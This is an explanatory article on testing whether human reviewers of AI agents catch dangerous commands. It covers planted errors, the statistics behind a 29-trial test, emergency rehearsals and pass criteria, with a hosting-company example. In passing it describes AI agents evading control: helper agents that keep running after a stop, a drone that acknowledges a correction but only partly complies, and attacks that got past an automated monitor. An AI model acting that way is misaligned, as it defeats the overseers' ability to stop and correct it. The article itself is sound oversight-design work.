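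Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who object less often or stop asking for more information. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, since an experienced reviewer works faster and a better agent makes fewer mistakes to object to. Tracking them can also become workplace surveillance, and people may learn to game the measures. For example, a clerk who has to spend a minute on each payment can leave the page open while she answers the phone. Planted errors are harder to game, and the company can respond to a missed one with a break, a change of task or retraining.

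## Designing a pre-deployment test, with a worked example

A developer can combine calculation, trials and rehearsals into one procedure. It should start with the cheapest steps, so that a role that can't work on paper never reaches the expensive ones. For a named role, the steps are:

1. Write down what the person must catch, and by when.
2. Calculate the time required and the utilisation.
3. Run a small trial.
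4. Run full-length sessions with planted errors.
5. Rehearse rare emergencies.
6. Compare the results with pass criteria chosen beforehand.
7. Decide whether to deploy.

Take the reviewer of 12 AI agents, who gets a request every 50 seconds on average and needs 40 seconds to answer each one. Suppose the agents maintain online shops for a hosting company and ask the reviewer before running any command that changes a live shop. Thirty-five engineers will take turns in the role, in eight-hour shifts.

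### What the reviewer must catch, and by when

"Prevent harm to customers" is too vague to test. The company could instead require the reviewer to refuse any command that would delete customer data, reveal a password or take a shop offline. For each kind of command, the company also has to note how late a refusal can come and still prevent the harm. In the company's first design, a command goes ahead if nobody has answered after five minutes, so the reviewer has five minutes to refuse it.

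The list of errors will be incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a general-purpose agent might take, and that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most deployers can afford. They conclude that people have to supervise agents while they run. If the reviewer has to catch what the developer's own tests missed, the developer has even more reason to test the reviewer.

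Some of the planted errors should therefore be ones the product team did not think of. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses from past work. Experts first take plenty of time to decide the right answer for each case, and the tester then counts how many of these cases reviewers catch under a normal workload.

### The calculation and a small trial

The queue calculation gives a utilisation of 0.8, with 22 per cent of answers taking longer than five minutes. In the first design, a command runs if nobody answers within five minutes, so even a perfect reviewer could stop only 78 per cent of the dangerous ones. The company changes the rule so that a command waits until someone answers, which means a slow answer delays work but doesn't let a command run unreviewed.

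Next, six of the engineers spend a morning reviewing 40 requests each, half of them dangerous, with no time limit. Dangerous requests are much rarer in real use, so this test can't measure how many the engineers would catch on the job, but it can show whether they are able to recognise them at all. If the six caught only 72 of the 120 dangerous requests with nothing to distract them, they would be unlikely to do better during a long shift, and the company should improve the information on the screen before testing further.

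The trial also checks handling time. If engineers took 50 seconds to read a safe request carefully, they would fall further and further behind, so they have only ten seconds to spare on each request. Suppose the six catch nearly everything and average 40 seconds.

### Why 29 planted errors

If reviewers miss 10 per cent of dangerous commands, they catch each one with a probability of 0.9 and n in a row with a probability of 0.9ⁿ. This falls to 5.2 per cent for 28 commands and 4.7 per cent for 29. So if reviewers catch 29 planted errors without a miss, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent. For any other maximum miss rate m, the number of errors is

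n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

rounded up. It is 59 for a miss rate of 5 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent.

The aerospace industry uses the same number, 29, to test people who look for cracks in metal parts. According to *Data Points*, an explainer from the standards organisation ASTM, an inspector who finds all 29 cracks passes. An inspector who misses one may get 17 more, and passes by finding all of those.

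If everyone faced 46 cracks, finding 45 would support the same claim. But offering the extra 17 only to people who need them makes the test easier to pass. An inspector who misses exactly 10 per cent of cracks has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.5 per cent chance of passing at the second, so the confidence is nearer 93 per cent than 95.

Good reviewers can also fail the test. A reviewer who catches 95 per cent of dangerous commands has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, and one who catches 99 per cent has a 75 per cent chance. A single miss therefore means that the company has not shown the role to be good enough, not that the role is bad.

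### One error in each session

If the tester planted all 29 errors in one shift of 576 requests, one request in 20 would be dangerous. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the overseer would probably score much better on the test than in real use. Planting one error per shift lowers the rate to one in 576, which is reasonably close to real use if one request in 1,000 is dangerous there, but the test would take 29 shifts, or 232 hours.

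A bad role fails the test much sooner. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands in their coding sessions, and reviewers who did equally badly would usually miss the error in the first session. The company only has to run all 29 sessions if the reviewers keep catching the errors. It could also begin with five planted errors per session, since people who miss errors when they are that common would probably miss a larger share when they are rarer.

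ASTM stresses that the 29 trials must be independent and involve the same type and size of defect. Repeated trials on one person are not independent, because a careless reviewer tends to miss one error after another, and somebody who has just found a planted error will be looking for the next. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that related errors in repeated trials of AI agents can likewise make a result look more certain than it is.

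The hosting company avoids this by giving each of its other 29 engineers one session. A company with only six reviewers could use a standard correction:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of sessions per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. With five sessions each and a correlation of 0.2, 30 sessions provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Thirty catches without a miss would then show only that the miss rate is below about 16 per cent, and the company would need about 52 sessions to show that it is below 10 per cent. If one employee did every session, the result would not apply to the colleague who fills in during holidays.

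The requirement that every defect be of the same type is harder to meet. Catching 29 commands that delete a database is poor evidence that people would catch a script that quietly copies passwords. Testing three types of command separately would take 87 sessions, 29 for each. A company that can't run that many can mix the types, but its result is then an average for that mix and may hide a type that almost everyone misses.

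The sessions also have to measure false alarms. NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) explains that NASA's standard requires a measurement of false calls but sets no maximum, so each test's planners have to choose one. The guidebook uses 1 per cent in its examples, which for the hosting company would mean about six wrongly refused commands per shift. Somebody should check every refusal afterwards, because a supposedly safe command may turn out to be dangerous.

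### Rehearsing the emergencies

The company should also rehearse a few events that sessions with one bad command don't cover, such as a shared service failing and all 12 agents asking for help at once, or an agent already deleting files. Each rehearsal should start while the reviewer is busy with ordinary requests.

The test should time the response until the harm stops. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. An automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

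A rehearsal should also include a flood of alerts. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 alerts would overwhelm a team that reviews about 50 a week. At that pace the team would need 100 weeks, though it would presumably work faster in an emergency.

After the reviewer presses stop, the tester should check what is still running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how an agent can hand parts of its task to helper agents, which may continue after the main agent has stopped. In that case, the harm would continue even though the reviewer had done everything right.

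### Pass criteria and the risk that remains

The company has to choose its pass marks before the first session, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. Catching 26 of 29 errors sounds good, for example, but it is compatible with a miss rate of almost 25 per cent. The hosting company might choose these:

| What the tester measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands refused | All 29 |
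| Safe commands refused | At most 2 in 100 |
| Average handling time over a whole shift | At most 40 seconds |
| Time to end each rehearsed emergency | At most half the time available |
| Agents still running after a stop | None |

The role should pass only if it meets every mark, because fast answers can't make up for missed commands. The marks are partly value judgements. In the Dagstuhl report, Langer and colleagues note that legal criteria alone can't determine how much oversight is sufficient. The managers who will answer for any harm should therefore choose the marks, and the tester should explain what each one implies.

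To see what they imply, the company can calculate how many dangerous commands will still get through. A shift has 576 requests. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the average shift contains 0.576 dangerous commands, and

uncaught commands per shift = 0.576 × (1 − catch rate)

| Catch rate | Uncaught per shift | Uncaught in 250 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.50 | 124 |
| 60% | 0.23 | 58 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 14 |
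| 99% | 0.006 | 1.4 |

An overseer with the same catch rate as Anthropic's testers would let at least one dangerous command through in about two shifts out of five. Even if the role passes the test with 29 catches, the person in it could let through as many as 14 a year. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is that a shop goes offline for ten minutes, but not if a customer's records could be permanently lost.

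A stricter test would hardly solve this, since showing a catch rate of 99 per cent would take 299 sessions. For the worst commands, the company needs a safeguard that works even when the reviewer misses them, such as a backup that the agents can't delete. The table also depends on the assumption that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If the true figure is one in 200, all the table's counts of uncaught commands should be five times as high.

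### What to do after a failure

Suppose that four of the first ten engineers approve the planted command. The tester should ask each of them which of the four steps went wrong, since the remedy depends on it. The company has several options:

- It can reduce the number of requests. With six agents per reviewer, utilisation falls to 0.4, and each shift contains half as many dangerous commands even if people catch no larger a share of them.
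- It can allow more time. This helps engineers who rushed, but not those who weren't paying attention.
- It can add staff. If two people read every command and each misses 40 per cent, together they would miss 16 per cent if their mistakes were independent. In practice they would miss more, because both would find the same commands difficult.
- It can add an automated check. If the check and the reviewer together missed the same share as in Anthropic's experiment, 0.06 dangerous commands would get through per shift instead of 0.5.
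- It can build in a safe stop, so that an agent without a clear answer does only what somebody can undo. It first has to establish that stopping is safe. The Dagstuhl participants found it difficult to say what a "safe state" means for a system that matches people with jobs, for example.
- It can decide not to deploy the agents, or let them propose changes that engineers carry out themselves.

If an automated check filters work before it reaches the reviewer, a test that puts errors straight into the reviewer's queue leaves out the errors that the check wrongly lets through. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all of the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They report that nobody has yet run or published such a test of the people who review alerts at leading AI companies. Anthropic's experiment tested people who use a coding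 agent, which is a different role.

After any change, the company should repeat the test with errors that the product team has not seen. Anthropic did this with its automated check. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, shared some of the attacks that had got past the check, and Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then tested it on a separate set of attacks that it had kept secret. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

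The company also has to report every attempt. A role with a miss rate of exactly 10 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing the 29-error test in one attempt, but a 21 per cent chance of passing at least once in five.

### Checklists or experiments

All this is a lot of work, so a company might prefer a checklist. In their paper on testing compliance with Article 14, Langer and colleagues describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. Auditors already use checklists, and they are cheap. But no checklist can be complete, since somebody could always add another required skill or a limit on shift length.

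Experiments can show whether people actually catch errors, but running them takes time and staff who know how to run studies with people. Reaching a reliable conclusion may take several studies, which is hard for small businesses. Results from one context may also not apply in another. Langer and colleagues contrast the overseer of a self-driving car, who may have to stay alert for hours, with people who oversee hiring or credit decisions and may need training in ethical reasoning.

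They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The accounts clerk who clicked "pause" had a stop button, but it did not stop the payment. Formal qualifications can also mislead. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that when experienced, certified inspectors take realistic tests of inspecting nuclear plants with ultrasound, the pass rate at the first attempt is rarely above 50 per cent.

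It would be better to use the checklist only to reject a role. If there is no stop button, the company knows something is wrong without running an experiment. But even if the role meets every item on the checklist, the company still has to test whether the reviewer catches problems.

The size of the experiment can depend on the possible harm. If each uncaught command costs the hosting company €5,000, it would lose about €620,000 a year at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Twenty-nine days of engineers' time, the tester and a safe copy of the shops would together cost much less. For agents that only tidy up product descriptions, the calculation and the small trial may be enough. Companies can also reuse some findings from elsewhere. For example, rare errors are probably easier to miss in most roles, but the exact catch rate has to be measured in the role itself.

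### Proposals for military agents

Armed forces have begun to buy AI agents that help commanders plan operations and assign tasks, with public promises of rigorous testing and human oversight. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices to see whether the practices could support such promises. They argue that a person supervising an agent needs an accurate idea of what it is doing and will do next, the authority and time to intervene, and a manageable number of things to watch.

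The review did not assess how to test for this, because doing so requires studies of people that it did not cover. It calls this the largest gap, and concludes that until there are criteria, the promise of oversight depends on an operator being present, not on evidence that the operator oversees anything. It also notes that operators have the least time to intervene when operations are moving fastest. A test at an average pace would therefore miss the most important conditions, for the hosting company as well as for an army.

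Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes testing whether an agent changes its behaviour when a person corrects it. The measure is

correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour / intended change

A ratio of 1 means the correction took full effect. To pass, an agent needs a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. In an invented example, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.4. During a mission, operators would also send small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands, to check that the agents still respond.

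Sahoo combines six such measures and takes the lowest as the overall score, so one serious weakness is enough to restrict what the agents may do. The thresholds are not based on experiments, and none of the six measures counts how many errors the commander notices. The proposal therefore covers the last of the four steps, acting, and would complement a test with planted errors. The hosting company could use the ratio in its rehearsals. If a reviewer tells an agent to leave ten shops alone and it leaves only six, the ratio is 0.6, even if the agent promptly replied "understood".

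### Planting errors without announcing them

The company has to keep some details secret to test whether its engineers notice errors, but it doesn't have to deceive them about the whole exercise. Anthropic's testers probably behaved more naturally because they didn't know what the evaluation measured, but this also meant they agreed to something they didn't fully understand. Employees can't easily refuse their employer, so the company should tell them that some sessions contain planted errors, what it records and who will see the results. It can keep the timing and the kind of error secret.

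This openness can inflate the results. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much people catch in real use, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The hosting company can reduce the effect by leaving some sessions without a planted error and asking engineers not to discuss their sessions until everyone has finished.

The planted command must be harmless even if somebody approves it, as it was in Anthropic's experiment. The company should not use the results to punish anyone. Each engineer is tested on only one error, so a miss is very weak evidence about that person. Even someone who catches 90 per cent of errors has a one in ten chance of missing it. Engineers who fear for their jobs may also start refusing everything.

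Planted errors in live work also take time away from real customers and may lead a reviewer to dismiss a real attack as another test. The company should reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, and tell reviewers to treat everything else as real. Other professions accept similar tests. According to Pistillo and colleagues, US clinical laboratories must process some samples, alongside those of real patients, without being told the results, which the regulator already knows. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* considers adding fictional patients to radiologists' work and includes a survey of radiologists. The company could likewise ask its engineers what they would find fair before it designs the test.

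### When to test again

A test result describes the role as it was on the day of the test. In their paper on compliance, Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat an experiment, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to do so. The hosting company would also have reason to repeat its test if it introduced a new screen, gave the agents new permissions, had a serious near miss, or saw handling times outside the range in the test.

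Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can change its behaviour without being updated, so waiting for a new software version isn't enough. One method they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the system from the day of the test, regularly give it a sample of the live system's inputs and check whether the two still behave alike. They also recommend setting expiry conditions for test evidence and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The company could let its approval lapse after a year unless somebody renews it.

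Some changes can be assessed without another 29 sessions. If a manager wants to add a thirteenth agent, the queueing formula shows that the average time to answer would rise from 200 to 300 seconds, which may be reason enough to refuse. A new screen needs another small trial, and full sessions if people read requests differently on it.

A better agent is also a reason to test again. If an update reduced dangerous commands from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, reviewers would see one about every nine shifts instead of every other shift, and they might catch a smaller share of them. The shops would probably still be safer, because even a reviewer who caught nothing would let through only 0.12 dangerous commands per shift. But the company could no longer rely on the catch rate measured before the update.
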